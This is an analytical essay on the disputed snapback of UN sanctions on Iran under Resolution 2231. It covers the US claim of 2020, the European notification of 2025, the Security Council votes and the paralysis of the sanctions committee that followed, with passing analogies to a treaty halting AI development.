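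Guterres presented this as staying out of the dispute. But sanctions without a committee or experts look much like no sanctions, and Gowan and colleagues had predicted that opponents of the United States would treat his inaction as proof that the claim had failed. His reasoning was also rather circular, since he declined to act because the presidents had not acted, and they had declined to act because the members disagreed. Nobody ruled that the United States lacked standing, but the effect was much the same as if someone had.

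Goldberg, writing the day after Djani's answer, thought Indonesia had the procedure backwards and that the Council should have presumed the complaint valid unless a member moved to reject it. The United States could then have blocked such a motion with what diplomats call the double veto. A permanent member first vetoes the claim that a motion is procedural, which makes the motion substantive, and then vetoes the motion itself. Goldberg warned that Indonesia, a member without a veto, was weakening the veto of the permanent members.

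His complaint has some merit, but his remedy would have let the United States decide whether it had standing. Any permanent member could then start the snapback, participant or not, and the words "JCPOA participant State" would restrain only countries without a veto.

Djani's reason for doing nothing creates the opposite difficulty. If a president may ignore a notification whenever the members disagree, Russia or China can stop any snapback by objecting to it, which gives them back the veto that the clause was designed to remove. Objections from thirteen of the fifteen members are a stronger reason than a lack of consensus. But even a large majority is a questionable basis for refusing, because the reverse veto was supposed to let one permanent member bring back sanctions against the wishes of all the others. If the majority can deny that a notification exists, it can keep the sanctions relief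 in place even when a permanent member would veto a resolution to do so.

So an automatic default works only if someone accepts that its starting condition has been met. In 2020 this left the two Council presidents to decide whether the process could start, a role the drafters had not described. Each held the office for a month, and neither had any special authority to interpret the resolution.

The United States could have avoided most of this trouble by remaining a participant and starting the snapback from inside the deal. Weller remarks that it could easily have ended the deal this way, and Graf agrees that a real participant's notification would have brought the sanctions back. Iran was keeping its commitments when Trump withdrew, so an immediate American declaration would have looked like a false alarm, but the test in paragraph 11 is only what the accusing state "believes". Weller's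 "easily" may be too strong, since Russia and China rejected the 2025 declaration by three states that had never left. Staying in would at least have removed the main objection of America's European allies.

### Withdrawing the claim

Joe Biden had campaigned on returning to the deal if Iran complied with it again. On 18 February 2021 his acting ambassador, Richard Mills, told the Council that the United States "hereby withdraws" three letters, as the Daily Journal reported. The UN's record of the US Mission's *Letter dated 18 February 2021 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2021) identifies them as the notification of 20 August 2020, the legal memorandum of 21 August and the letter of 21 September announcing that the sanctions were back. Mills also said that the old sanctions, which Resolution 2231 had ended, remained terminated.

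State Department officials said the withdrawal would help them work with allies on Iran in the Security Council, according to JINSA's *2021 Letter to the UNSC Reversing Snapback*. They called it common sense and denied it was a concession to Tehran, the Arms Control Association reported.

If Pompeo had been right in September that the sanctions had returned, only a new Council decision could have lifted them. Mills's letter withdrawing that claim five months later therefore makes sense only if the sanctions had never returned. Gowan and colleagues had wondered how a Biden administration might reverse the claim, and guessed that diplomats would not let procedural technicalities stop it. No government insisted on a new resolution, and the Council didn't adopt one.

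Iran accepted the outcome, but its ambassador, Takht Ravanchi (2021), wrote to the Council that the United States was still not a participant and that withdrawing the letters gave it no rights under either the deal or the resolution.

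## What an accuser must show and do first, and the European declaration of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the deal, so their notification of 28 August 2025 avoided the objection that defeated the American one five years earlier. Iran, Russia and China still rejected it, saying that the three European countries had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, broken their promises and negotiated in bad faith.

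### The accuser only has to believe it

Resolution 2231 sets a low standard of proof. Under paragraph 11, a participant state starts the countdown by notifying the Council of an issue that it "believes" to be significant non-performance. No inspector, court or committee has to confirm the breach. The British representative told the Council in September 2025 that such a notification was all the resolution required, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

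A low standard makes sense when the accused controls the evidence. If the drafters had required a finding by the IAEA, Iran could have delayed the sanctions by keeping inspectors out. But paragraph 11 does little to prevent false alarms, because an accuser with weak evidence can start the countdown as easily as one with strong evidence. Presumably the accuser must honestly believe its claim, but nobody is responsible for checking that it does.

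The E3 still brought evidence. Their UN representatives, Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025), forwarded the three foreign ministers' notification with *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*. The ministers wrote that their belief was "based on clear factual evidence", and they cited IAEA reports throughout. They added that each country was acting "individually", probably so that a flaw in one country's claim would not invalidate the other two.

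### What the inspectors measured

The ministers compared the deal's limits with two IAEA reports, one from November 2019, a few months after Iran began exceeding the limits, and one from 31 May 2025. These are the main figures:

| | Limit in the deal | November 2019 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg | 372.3 kg | 8,413.3 kg |
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67% | 4.5% | 60% |
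| Enrichment at Fordow | None | Restarted | Two sets of advanced centrifuges making 60% material |
| Heavy water, used in some reactors that can produce plutonium | 130 tonnes | Over the limit (132.7 tonnes by February 2020) | Unknown |

Iran had enriched 408.6 kilograms of its 2025 uranium stock to 60 per cent. That amount had grown by almost half since February, according to the Associated Press's *Iran has amassed even more near weapons-grade uranium, UN watchdog says*. The E3 counted more than nine "significant quantities", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive.

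The E3's *Iran nuclear* (2025), a letter of 8 August from the same ministers, puts the whole stock at more than 40 times the limit, although 8,400 divided by 300 is only 28. The figures probably differ because the limit applies to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, while the IAEA weighs only the uranium in it. Measured as uranium alone, the limit is about 203 kilograms and Iran had about 41 times as much, but it was far over the limit by either measure.

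The IAEA also reported that Iran had stopped allowing the extra monitoring it accepted under the deal and had stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Before the June 2025 strikes, the agency had already lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's centrifuges and heavy water, meaning it no longer had an unbroken record of where they were.

After the strikes Iran suspended its cooperation altogether. The IAEA (2025) told its governing board that it aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, and so had reminded Iran on 30 July that a check was overdue. The last figure for the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kilograms on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. It is based on Iran's own information and on inspections up to the day before, according to the Associated Press' *Iran increased stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium before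 Israeli attack* (2025). When the E3 sent their notification, nobody outside Iran had checked that material for eleven weeks.

The E3 drew conclusions that went beyond the measurements. They called Iran's breaches deliberate and said the 60 per cent stock had no credible civilian justification. The IAEA had reported that no other country without nuclear weapons was producing such material, which supports the E3's inference, but the judgment about Iran's purpose was their own. They also cited the agency's statement that it could not give assurance that the programme was peaceful. That statement does not mean the agency had found a weapon. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, had warned in June that poor cooperation was preventing independent checks, according to UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (2025).

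Before the strikes, Iran's UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, responded to the figures in the Iranian Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 11 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025). He wrote that the IAEA had found no evidence of Iran diverting material to weapons, and that nine significant quantities were trivial beside the 240,530 under safeguards worldwide. The comparison is weak because the worry was how close Iran's material was to weapons grade. He also quoted Grossi as saying that enrichment under safeguards is not forbidden in itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid it, but the deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, and the snapback depends on the deal's limits.

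So the E3 did not have to show that Iran wanted a bomb. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) recounts that the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025. The E3 did not need that finding either, because the safeguards agreement is separate from the deal and the finding was not a step in the snapback.

### Who defected first

Iran's main defence was that it had a right to exceed the limits. It relied on paragraph 26 of the deal, which records its warning that it might stop performing its commitments if American sanctions returned. The United States withdrew on 8 May 2018, and Iran began reducing its compliance exactly a year later. In a letter that the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) published on 27 August, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called the reductions "remedial measures" and said Iran had designed them to be reversible and to press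 the others to comply. On that view, Iran had not defected, so the E3 had no defection to declare.

The wording of paragraph 11 makes this difficult because its test is non-performance, and a state can fail to perform for a good reason. But the E3's reading is awkward too, because Iran's only useful remedy was to stop performing, and any other participant could then bring the UN sanctions back. Araghchi objected that this pits "remedy against remedy". He has a point, since a right to stop performing is of little use if exercising it lets others take away the sanctions relief Iran was trying to protect.

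Iran and the E3 largely agree on the dates. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran says that European governments then failed to deliver the trade they had promised. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and in October 2023 the Europeans cited Iran's breaches when they kept sanctions they were due to lift. The E3 started the snapback in 2025. Each government described its own step as a response to someone else's. Iran and the E3 disagree about which steps were defections, and about whether Iran could hold the E3 responsible for an American decision that the E3 had opposed.

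No institution had the authority to settle this. The IAEA can measure uranium, but it has no mandate to judge whether European governments did enough to support trade with Iran. The Joint Commission was made up of the states in the dispute. The Advisory Board could only give an opinion, and the parties never set one up for this dispute. The Security Council could vote, but its members included France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two countries under an AI halt could end up in the same position, each describing its own resumption as a response to the other's.

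### Had the E3 finished the dispute procedure?

Iran, Russia and China argued that the E3 had to complete the steps in paragraph 36 of the deal before going to the Council. Polyanskiy, Russia's acting envoy, reads the deal and Resolution 2231 as a single document because the deal is an annex to the resolution. On his reading, paragraph 11 of the resolution depends on paragraph 36 of the deal. The three countries' foreign ministers wrote in a joint letter that the E3's letter "cannot be regarded as a notification", according to the Iranian Foreign Ministry.

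The deal's text gives them some support. Paragraph 36 places the notification at the end of the procedure, and under paragraph 37 it should include a description of the accuser's good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. The E3 evidently had this in mind, because they titled a section of their letter "Good faith efforts by E3". But an accuser can describe its efforts without having completed every step. Paragraph 11 of the resolution, which starts the countdown, does not mention the procedure, and paragraph 10 only encourages participants to use it. In a later letter the E3 (2025) insisted that they had followed the procedure in the resolution "to the letter", which is easier to defend than a claim that they completed the procedure in the deal.

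The E3 also gave the Council a history of their complaint:

- On 14 January 2020 they referred Iran to the Joint Commission. Josep Borrell, the EU official who coordinated the deal, acknowledged the referral the same day.
- The participants agreed that they needed more time, and the Commission met on 26 February. Borrell's office described that meeting as a follow-up to his statement of 24 January and recorded "serious concerns" about Iran's nuclear commitments.
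- In June 2020 the E3 asked for a meeting of ministers. The Commission met in September and twice in December, the second time at ministerial level.
- Talks in 2021 and 2022 on restoring the whole deal failed, and the E3 say that Iran twice rejected the coordinator's proposals.

In a statement forwarded by Polyanskiy (2025) in *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, Russia's foreign ministry maintained that the Commission had never met to consider the E3's complaint and that nobody had activated the procedure. In an earlier note, Polyanskiy also said that the Commission had never decided to activate it. This last objection is weak, because paragraph 36 lets a participant refer a complaint and does not require the Commission to accept it first.

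Sedehi likewise writes that the Commission never convened after the E3's referral, but the February meeting makes that hard to accept as stated. It is more convincing to say that the Commission met but never formally considered the complaint or closed the stage. Security Council Report describes the E3 as having suspended the process. The missing Advisory Board matters less, because paragraph 36 provides for one only if the accuser or the accused asks for it.

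The E3 had made much the same objection to Iran five years earlier, and they repeated it in August 2025. They wrote that Iran had activated the procedure only in July 2020, more than a year after it began reducing its commitments, and that the other participants had never recognised any earlier attempt. Araghchi replied that Iran had invoked paragraph 36 on 10 May 2018, two days after the American withdrawal. The Commission met on 25 May at Iran's request, and the ministers met on 6 July to review what they called "unresolved issues". Araghchi added that if a complaint needed recognition from every participant, the E3's own complaint would fail too, since Iran, Russia and China had rejected it.

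Each side had made a complaint and held some meetings, but neither had formally completed the procedure. If meetings are enough, Iran was entitled to reduce its commitments in 2019, and the E3 were entitled to notify the Council. If they aren't, neither side had done what the procedure required. The E3 could then fall back on paragraph 11 of the resolution, and Iran on paragraph 26 of the deal. The E3's fallback is stronger, because paragraph 11 is a binding decision of the Council, while paragraph 26 only records what Iran said it would do.

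The E3 had the support of the coordinator, whom the participants had made responsible for keeping the records. Borrell had acknowledged the E3's complaint of January 2020 and Iran's of July 2020, and his successor, Kaja Kallas, told Iran in August 2025 that there had been no others. But Kallas also represented the European Union, which had its own sanctions on Iran, and Iran came to see her as an opponent. In his reply to her, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Araghchi pointed out that she had called for an end to Iran's nuclear programme and questioned whether she could be impartial.

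### The clean-hands argument

Lawyers use "clean hands" to mean that a party cannot enforce an agreement it is breaking itself. Araghchi (2025), in *Letter from Seyed Abbas Araghchi Minister of Foreign Affairs*, took the idea further. He argued that being a participant is "a dynamic condition contingent upon good faith compliance", and that the E3's own conduct had therefore lost them that status and the right to use the snapback.

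He listed many European failures. In July 2018 the remaining participants made eleven commitments to offset the American withdrawal, and Iran says the Europeans delivered none of them in any useful form. European companies and banks largely obeyed the American sanctions. On 18 October 2023, Transition Day under the deal, the EU and the E3 were due to lift further sanctions and did not. They later added new ones, including measures against Iranian airlines and shipping companies.

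The E3 answered that they had kept their commitments throughout. They pointed out that they had held back from using the snapback for years and had set up INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran despite American pressure. Araghchi called INSTEX "inadequate and symbolic". The E3's claim of full compliance is also hard to reconcile with Transition Day. They could argue that Iran's breaches had released them from lifting the remaining sanctions, but Iran makes the same kind of argument about its uranium.

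Iran, Russia and China cited the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia as legal authority. South Africa had governed the territory under an international mandate, which the UN General Assembly had ended because of South Africa's conduct. The Court advised that South Africa had to leave. In its reasoning, it stated that a party that disowns or does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the relationship.

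That principle fits the E3 only loosely. A UN body had already decided that South Africa had broken its obligations, but none had decided this about the E3. The Court has also become more cautious since, as Sedehi shows. In Jadhav (India v. Pakistan) and Certain Iranian Assets (Iran v. United States), it refused to let the claimant's own misconduct bar the claim. In the second case, it left open whether the argument might matter when it judged the merits. Iran was the claimant there, so it had benefited from the caution that now weakened its argument against the E3.

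Rulings on which claims a court will hear don't settle who may notify the Council, because a notification is not a lawsuit. Sedehi suggests that Iran, Russia and China would do better to rely on reciprocity and good faith. Even on those grounds, a clean-hands rule would be hard to apply without a judge. Each accuser would first have to defend its own record, and the accused would have a strong incentive to prolong that argument until the snapback expired. Araghchi's version would also hurt Iran, because if states lose their status by failing to comply, Iran would lose its own for holding 41 times the permitted uranium.

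Drafters might avoid some of this with a narrower rule that disqualifies an accuser only after a named body, which the deal lacked, has found it in breach. Such a rule would have left the E3's standing intact and would still stop the worst offender from using the clause.

### The offer and the charge of bad faith

The E3 had offered in July 2025 to extend Resolution 2231 in return for talks, cooperation with the IAEA and steps on the enriched uranium. The E3's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025), issued on the day of the notification, kept that offer open. "It does not mark the end of diplomacy," the British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told reporters on 29 August, according to UNifeed's *UN / Iran E3 Snapback Mechanism* (2025).

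Iran saw the offer as blackmail. Iravani had complained in June that the procedure existed to protect the deal, and that the E3 were using it to make Iran accept a different one. The complaint had some basis, because the E3 wanted Iran to negotiate with the United States, which had left the deal and had just bombed Iran, and nothing in the 2015 text obliged Iran to do that. In a statement on the day of the notification, the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) added that it was bad faith to use the snapback when an attack by a former participant had badly damaged Iran's nuclear sites. The E3 replied that they had taken no part in planning or carrying out the attacks.

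On the other hand, the E3 did not have to offer an extension, and could have notified the Council in July without naming any conditions. They also counted seven rounds of meetings with Iran over the previous year. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) recounts that Iranian and European diplomats met in Geneva on 25 August and failed to agree on what Iran should do. The day before, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had called the nuclear issue "unsolvable". Araghchi wrote on 27 August that the resolution had to expire on schedule and that any other course would be a bad precedent. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station that week, but the E3's concerns lay elsewhere.

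Iran's best evidence was the agreement on resuming inspections that it signed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. Russia told the Council that the agreement covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including the bombed ones. Araghchi said that he had reached an understanding with the French foreign minister two days before the Council's second vote, and that American pressure had undone it.

France gave a different account in the Council on 26 September, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Its representative described eight days of further talks, including some with Iran's president. He said that Iran had refused specific steps and had not met "a minimal demand" to explain where about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. He added that Iran had proposed "intermediate options" in place of talks with the United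 States.

The Cairo agreement partly addressed the E3's condition on inspections, but Iran still had to let the inspectors in. Progress was limited, and Iran had declared the agreement void by November, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). The agreement also left the other two conditions unmet. The charge of bad faith is strongest against the demand for talks with Washington and weakest against the demand to account for the uranium. But under Resolution 2231, the charge had no effect on the countdown. The accused could not stop the process by showing that it had made a fair offer, though the accuser could stop it if it considered the issue resolved.

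### The votes of September 2025

No member proposed a draft to continue the sanctions relief in the first ten days, so the duty passed to the Council's president. South Korea held the presidency in September and put forward a draft, as Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports. Russia objected before the vote on 19 September that there was no legal, political or procedural reason to invoke the snapback. China warned that a hasty vote might make the confrontation worse. The Council voted all the same:

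- Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour.
- The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Denmark, Greece, Slovenia, Panama, Somalia and Sierra Leone voted against.
- South Korea and Guyana abstained.

The draft received only four of the nine votes it needed, so the permanent members did not need to use their reverse veto. South Korea abstained on its own draft. Its representative said that the vote followed the terms of Resolution 2231 and that the abstention was meant to encourage diplomacy.

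Russia and China held that no valid notification existed, which would have meant there was nothing to vote on. But if the notification was valid and they stayed away, they would have done nothing to preserve the sanctions relief. Both voted yes. Russia explained that it rejected the European attempt but supported the draft's only operative paragraph, which would have kept the sanctions lifted. China said it voted yes because it wanted the Council's sanctions to stay terminated.

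Those who voted no talked mostly about Iran's conduct. France said that Iran had exceeded all the deal's limits, and the United Kingdom warned that the draft would permanently end the old resolutions and take Iran's programme off the Council's agenda. Denmark supported the snapback as a consequence of Iran's non-compliance. Slovenia said it wanted to send a message that "a reset is urgently needed". Greece welcomed Iran's recent steps and asked for tangible commitments to follow. In UN Press' summary, only the United Kingdom defended the notification's legality in any detail. A member could vote no because it distrusted Iran, without taking a view on paragraph 36, so the count is weak evidence of what nine governments thought about the law.

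A week later, on 26 September, Russia and China asked the Council to extend Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. Russia's first version, from late August, would also have barred the Council from considering the substance of the Iranian issue during the extension. According to Security Council Report, European members and the United States objected that this would have disabled the snapback while appearing to prolong it. Russia and China removed the clause but added no conditions for Iran.

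The fifteen members split exactly as they had a week earlier, but gave more specific reasons. Denmark complained that the draft did not call for full cooperation with the IAEA. Sierra Leone welcomed the Cairo agreement but wanted "concrete and timebound steps" on access and enrichment. Slovenia also wanted precise conditions, and criticised both the attack on Iran's facilities and Iran's conduct. The United States called the draft "a hollow text". Pakistan and Algeria argued that diplomacy needed more time, while Guyana, which abstained, doubted that a technical extension would be enough.

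Araghchi praised the draft as a genuine attempt to keep diplomacy open, though a month earlier he had insisted that the resolution must expire on time. The Russian and Chinese version was easier for Iran to accept because it required nothing in return, and it failed for the same reason.

Russia said after the vote that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". The United Kingdom said the Council had completed the necessary steps the week before and that the sanctions would return that weekend.

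### The notifications of 2020 and 2025 compared

The American and European notifications used the same paragraph and made similar accusations, but the Council treated them very differently:

| | United States, August 2020 | E3, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Had left the deal in 2018; claimed a permanent right as a named participant | Never left; Iran said that their breaches had cost them the right |
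| Evidence | IAEA reports of Iran exceeding several limits, with enrichment still far below 60% | IAEA reports of much larger breaches, 408.6 kg at 60%, and lost access |
| Prior steps | No seat on the Joint Commission | Complaint opened in January 2020, extended, never formally concluded |
| Reaction in the Council | Thirteen members objected in writing | Four members voted to continue the relief, nine against |
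| The president's response | Indonesia and Niger proposed no draft | South Korea proposed a draft and held the vote |

The E3 opposed the American attempt at snapback in 2020 but triggered it themselves in 2025. World Nuclear News' *E3 respond to 'snapback' request on Iran agreement* reports that in August 2020 they told the Americans that the United States had "ceased to be a participant". They also urged it to avoid anything that would "deepen divisions in the Security Council". Araghchi quoted that advice back to them in 2025, according to the Iranian Foreign Ministry. The E3's positions are consistent on standing, since they had stayed in the deal and the United States hadn't, but less consistent on the value of Council unity.

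The evidence was much stronger in 2025, but that probably doesn't explain why the outcome differed. Pompeo's list of breaches in 2020 would easily have met a test based only on what the accuser believes, and governments mostly disputed his right to send the list rather than its contents. In 2025 Russia and China objected again, but without the European governments that had joined them in 2020.

Formally, the E3 needed no supporters, because France or the United Kingdom could have vetoed the South Korean draft even if every other member had voted for it. But support mattered earlier, when the president had to decide whether to treat the letter as a notification, a step the resolution does not mention. Indonesia had done nothing, citing the lack of agreement among members, while South Korea called the vote even though the Council was again divided.

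## What a disputed declaration changes in practice

The thirty days ran out on 27 September 2025, and governments have followed two incompatible versions of the law since. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025), France, Germany and the United Kingdom welcomed the return of the six old resolutions and urged every UN member to apply them. The United States agreed, but Russia, China and Iran held that the resolutions had not returned. When Resolution 2231 reached its scheduled end on 18 October, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told the UN that it had "definitively expired and terminated", according to Kurdistan24's *Iran to UN*.

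The two sides also disagree about whether the Security Council may still discuss Iran's nuclear programme, which was on its agenda under the title "Non-Proliferation". The E3 and their allies say only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired, so the item remains on the agenda. Russia and China say the whole resolution expired and the item came off the agenda with it, as Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains.

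Araghchi argued that the Council's two votes in September 2025 showed that its members did not agree the notification was valid. He also cited a document in which the 121 states of the Non-Aligned Movement stressed the importance of following Resolution 2231's timetable. Neither point proves much, because the snapback was meant to work without agreement and the thirty-day countdown is part of that timetable. But Araghchi could point to 2020, when disagreement in the Council had been enough to defeat the American snapback attempt.

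### The Secretariat's web page

In 2020 the UN Secretariat declined to support the sanctions while their status was uncertain. In 2025 it held that the old sanctions had applied again since 27 September, and it put the sanctions committee's website and the list of sanctioned people and companies back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The vote that South Korea called probably explains the change, because Secretary-General António Guterres could no longer say, as he had in 2020, that the Council had not acted.

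Russia asked him to take the announcement down. It argued that the Council had not agreed on the status of the sanctions and that Article 100 of the UN Charter, which protects the Secretariat's independence, required the staff not to take sides. The announcement was still online on 2 February 2026, when Sedehi took a screenshot of it.

Russia's argument applies equally to the outcome Russia wanted. If the Secretariat had left the old list offline, it would have sided with Russia in practice, as it did in 2020. It could perhaps have published both positions, but would still have had to decide whether to support the committee.

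The web page binds nobody, though a government that wants to apply the sanctions can cite it.

### A committee without a chair

The 1737 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it, oversees the sanctions. It decides who is on the sanctions list, considers exemption requests and looks into violations. All fifteen Council members sit on it. The chair proposes a decision, which passes if no member objects within ten days. Even meeting agendas require consensus, so Russia or China can block almost any committee action.

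The committee also has no chair. Russia and China do not accept that it exists, so Council members could not agree on who should lead it or the Council's other committees in 2026. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. Pakistan had suggested in March that the Council settle the other appointments separately, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

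The committee must report to the Council every 90 days. The United States held the Council presidency in March 2026, so it acted as chair and drafted a report. Russia and China blocked the report, along with the Council's programme of work for the month. In June, Colombia drafted a report covering nearly nine months and met the same objections. Each president still held a public meeting, but without a report to discuss.

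The committee has still made some decisions. By June it had received thirteen requests to exempt assets from the freeze, and all of them went through because no member formally objected, according to Security Council Report. Each time, Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise the committee, but they did object when the United States proposed updating the sanctions list. So they let through decisions that loosened the sanctions in particular cases and blocked those that would have helped to enforce them. This makes sense as policy, although lodging objections in the committee is slightly inconsistent with their claim that it no longer exists.

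### Two votes of 11 to 2

The Council created a Panel of Experts in 2010 to gather evidence on who was complying with the Iran sanctions. After the snapback, the UN's head of political affairs, Rosemary DiCarlo, proposed eight people to serve on it. Russia and China rejected them all, so the Panel had no members even though, in the Western view, it had a mandate.

That mandate also had an end date, whereas the committee's does not, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out. In September 2026 the United States asked the Council to renew the Panel for a year. The vote divided the Council exactly as a vote in March had, but with the opposite result:

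| | 12 March 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether to hold a meeting on the committee's work | Whether to renew the Panel for a year |
| In favour | 11 | 11 |
| Against | China, Russia | China, Russia |
| Abstaining | Pakistan, Somalia | Pakistan, Somalia |
| Type of decision | Procedural, so no veto | Substantive, so the veto applied |
| Result | The meeting went ahead | The draft failed |

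Russia asked for the procedural vote in March, then forced another on 9 June and lost by the same count. The Council split the same way over its agenda on 10 September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هيئة بحرية بريطانية*.

Some of the eleven governments that voted in favor had narrower reasons than support for the Western position. Liberia said its March vote reflected "no political alignment", only fidelity to the Charter, the Council's decisions and nuclear non-proliferation rules. Agreeing to hold a meeting also commits a government to less than applying sanctions does. Pakistan and Somalia abstained in 2026, although in September 2025 Pakistan had voted to continue the sanctions relief and Somalia had voted against it.

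Resolution 2231 allowed the sanctions to return without a vote but made no such provision for the work of the committee and the Panel. Once the thirty days were over, Russia and China could block that work with their ordinary veto and their power to object in the committee. If an international agreement to halt AI development required fresh consent for inspections after a disputed declaration, its inspectors could lose their mandate just when governments most needed to know what was happening.

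According to Mehr News Agency, the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said the draft on the Panel had no legal basis because the old resolutions had never come back into force. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have "shined the light" on forbidden defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. Both explanations could be true, and the legal objection is probably not Russia's only reason for opposing the draft, since it vetoed the renewal of the panel monitoring North Korea in March 2024, when no snapback was in dispute.

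The French ambassador raised the possibility of a monitoring team outside the UN, made up of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Governments set up such a team for North Korea after a similar veto. A team for Iran could collect and publish evidence, but Russia and China could easily dismiss its findings because three of its four members accused Iran. In June Liberia had proposed temporary reporting by the Secretariat. That would look more impartial, but the Council would have to request it, and Russia or China could veto the request.

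### Who applies the sanctions

It is hard to tell which countries apply the restored sanctions, partly because the Panel that would have collected the evidence is not doing so. The E3 said in September 2025 that they were urgently reintroducing the restrictions, and the European Union restored its own nuclear-related sanctions, including a ban on importing Iranian crude oil. Russia and China have told the committee that they do not consider themselves bound.

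In June 2026 France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates called on all UN members to apply the sanctions fully, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). Signing such a statement is much easier than policing banks. In November the US Treasury described suspected routes for evading American sanctions that ran from banks in China, Singapore and the United Kingdom to banks in the Emirates, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The United Kingdom and the Emirates, which both signed the June statement, had banks on those suspected routes.

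The thirteen exemption requests are better evidence that somebody applies the asset freeze, since there is little reason to ask for an exemption from a freeze that nobody enforces. But thirteen requests in nearly nine months are little evidence of what the other 190 or so UN members are doing. Sedehi expects many governments to hold back and cite the dispute as their reason. He adds that any state may now rely on the UN resolutions to justify its own measures against Iran. For governments that already wanted to act, this legal justification may be the main practical benefit.

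The arms embargo should be the clearest test, because the old resolutions plainly forbid certain transfers. The United States alleges that Russia has repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA. If so, Russia is acting as it said it would, on the view that the embargo ended in October 2020 and the helicopters were legal. The United States holds that supplying them broke a binding resolution. Without a Panel, no UN expert body has tested the allegations.

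### Separating the UN sanctions from everything else

Iran has been under so much pressure since 2025 that the effect of the UN sanctions is almost impossible to isolate. The main pressures have different origins:

| Pressure on Iran | Basis | Would it exist without the snapback? |
|---|---|---|
| Arms embargo, missile restrictions and asset freezes under the old resolutions | UN Security Council | No |
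| European sanctions restored in September 2025 | EU and national law | Probably not in the same form |
| Sanctions on Iranian oil, banks and digital currency firms | American law | Yes |
| Airstrikes, the blockade of Iranian ports and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz | War | Probably, since the first strikes came before the snapback |

The Iranian rial was at a record low in autumn 2025. That August, the Tehran Chamber of Commerce had forecast that, in a pessimistic scenario, a snapback could push the rial to 1.65 million to the dollar and inflation to 90 per cent. The chamber withdrew the forecast after the Revolutionary Guard's intelligence unit questioned its members, according to Iran International. The authorities evidently thought the forecast was damaging, and such expectations can weaken a currency before any sanctions take effect. But Iran had also just fought a war and had been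 under heavy American sanctions for seven years, so the rial's fall cannot be attributed to the snapback alone.

China remained a large buyer of Iranian oil. That shows a willingness to ignore American sanctions but isn't evidence of defiance of the UN ones, because the six old resolutions never banned buying Iranian oil. The US Treasury identified about $14.7 billion in transactions possibly linked to Iran's hidden banking networks, but that total doesn't isolate the snapback's effect because it covers January 2025 to August 2026, a period that includes months before and after the snapback.

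Shipping is even harder to interpret. Since the second war began in February 2026, Iran has effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz for long periods and the United States has blockaded Iranian ports. Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade* reports that Iran was still demanding an end to the blockade in November. The closures and the blockade are far more obvious causes of any drop in Iran's seaborne trade that year than a sanctions list on a UN website.

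### Did the snapback change what Iran did?

From January 2016 Iran knew that any participant could start the snapback. It kept to the deal's limits until 2019, but the deal had also promised it sanctions relief, so nobody can say how much of its compliance came from fear of the snapback. After 2019 the threat did not keep Iran within the limits. By September 2025 its stock of enriched uranium was 48 times the permitted amount, according to the E3.

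The threat may have weakened because the United States had already restored the sanctions that hurt most and the E3 had waited more than five years after their first complaint. The threat may also have kept Iran from doing something worse, such as leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Outsiders have no way to check this.

Supporters of the snapback can cite some progress after the E3's notification. Iran signed the Cairo agreement on inspections twelve days later. Shortly before the war of February 2026, it was also holding nuclear talks with the United States, which is roughly what the E3 had asked for. Critics answer that the inspections agreed in Cairo never properly resumed and that Iran then cancelled the agreement. In their view, the E3 used up their last means of pressure and gained nothing lasting.

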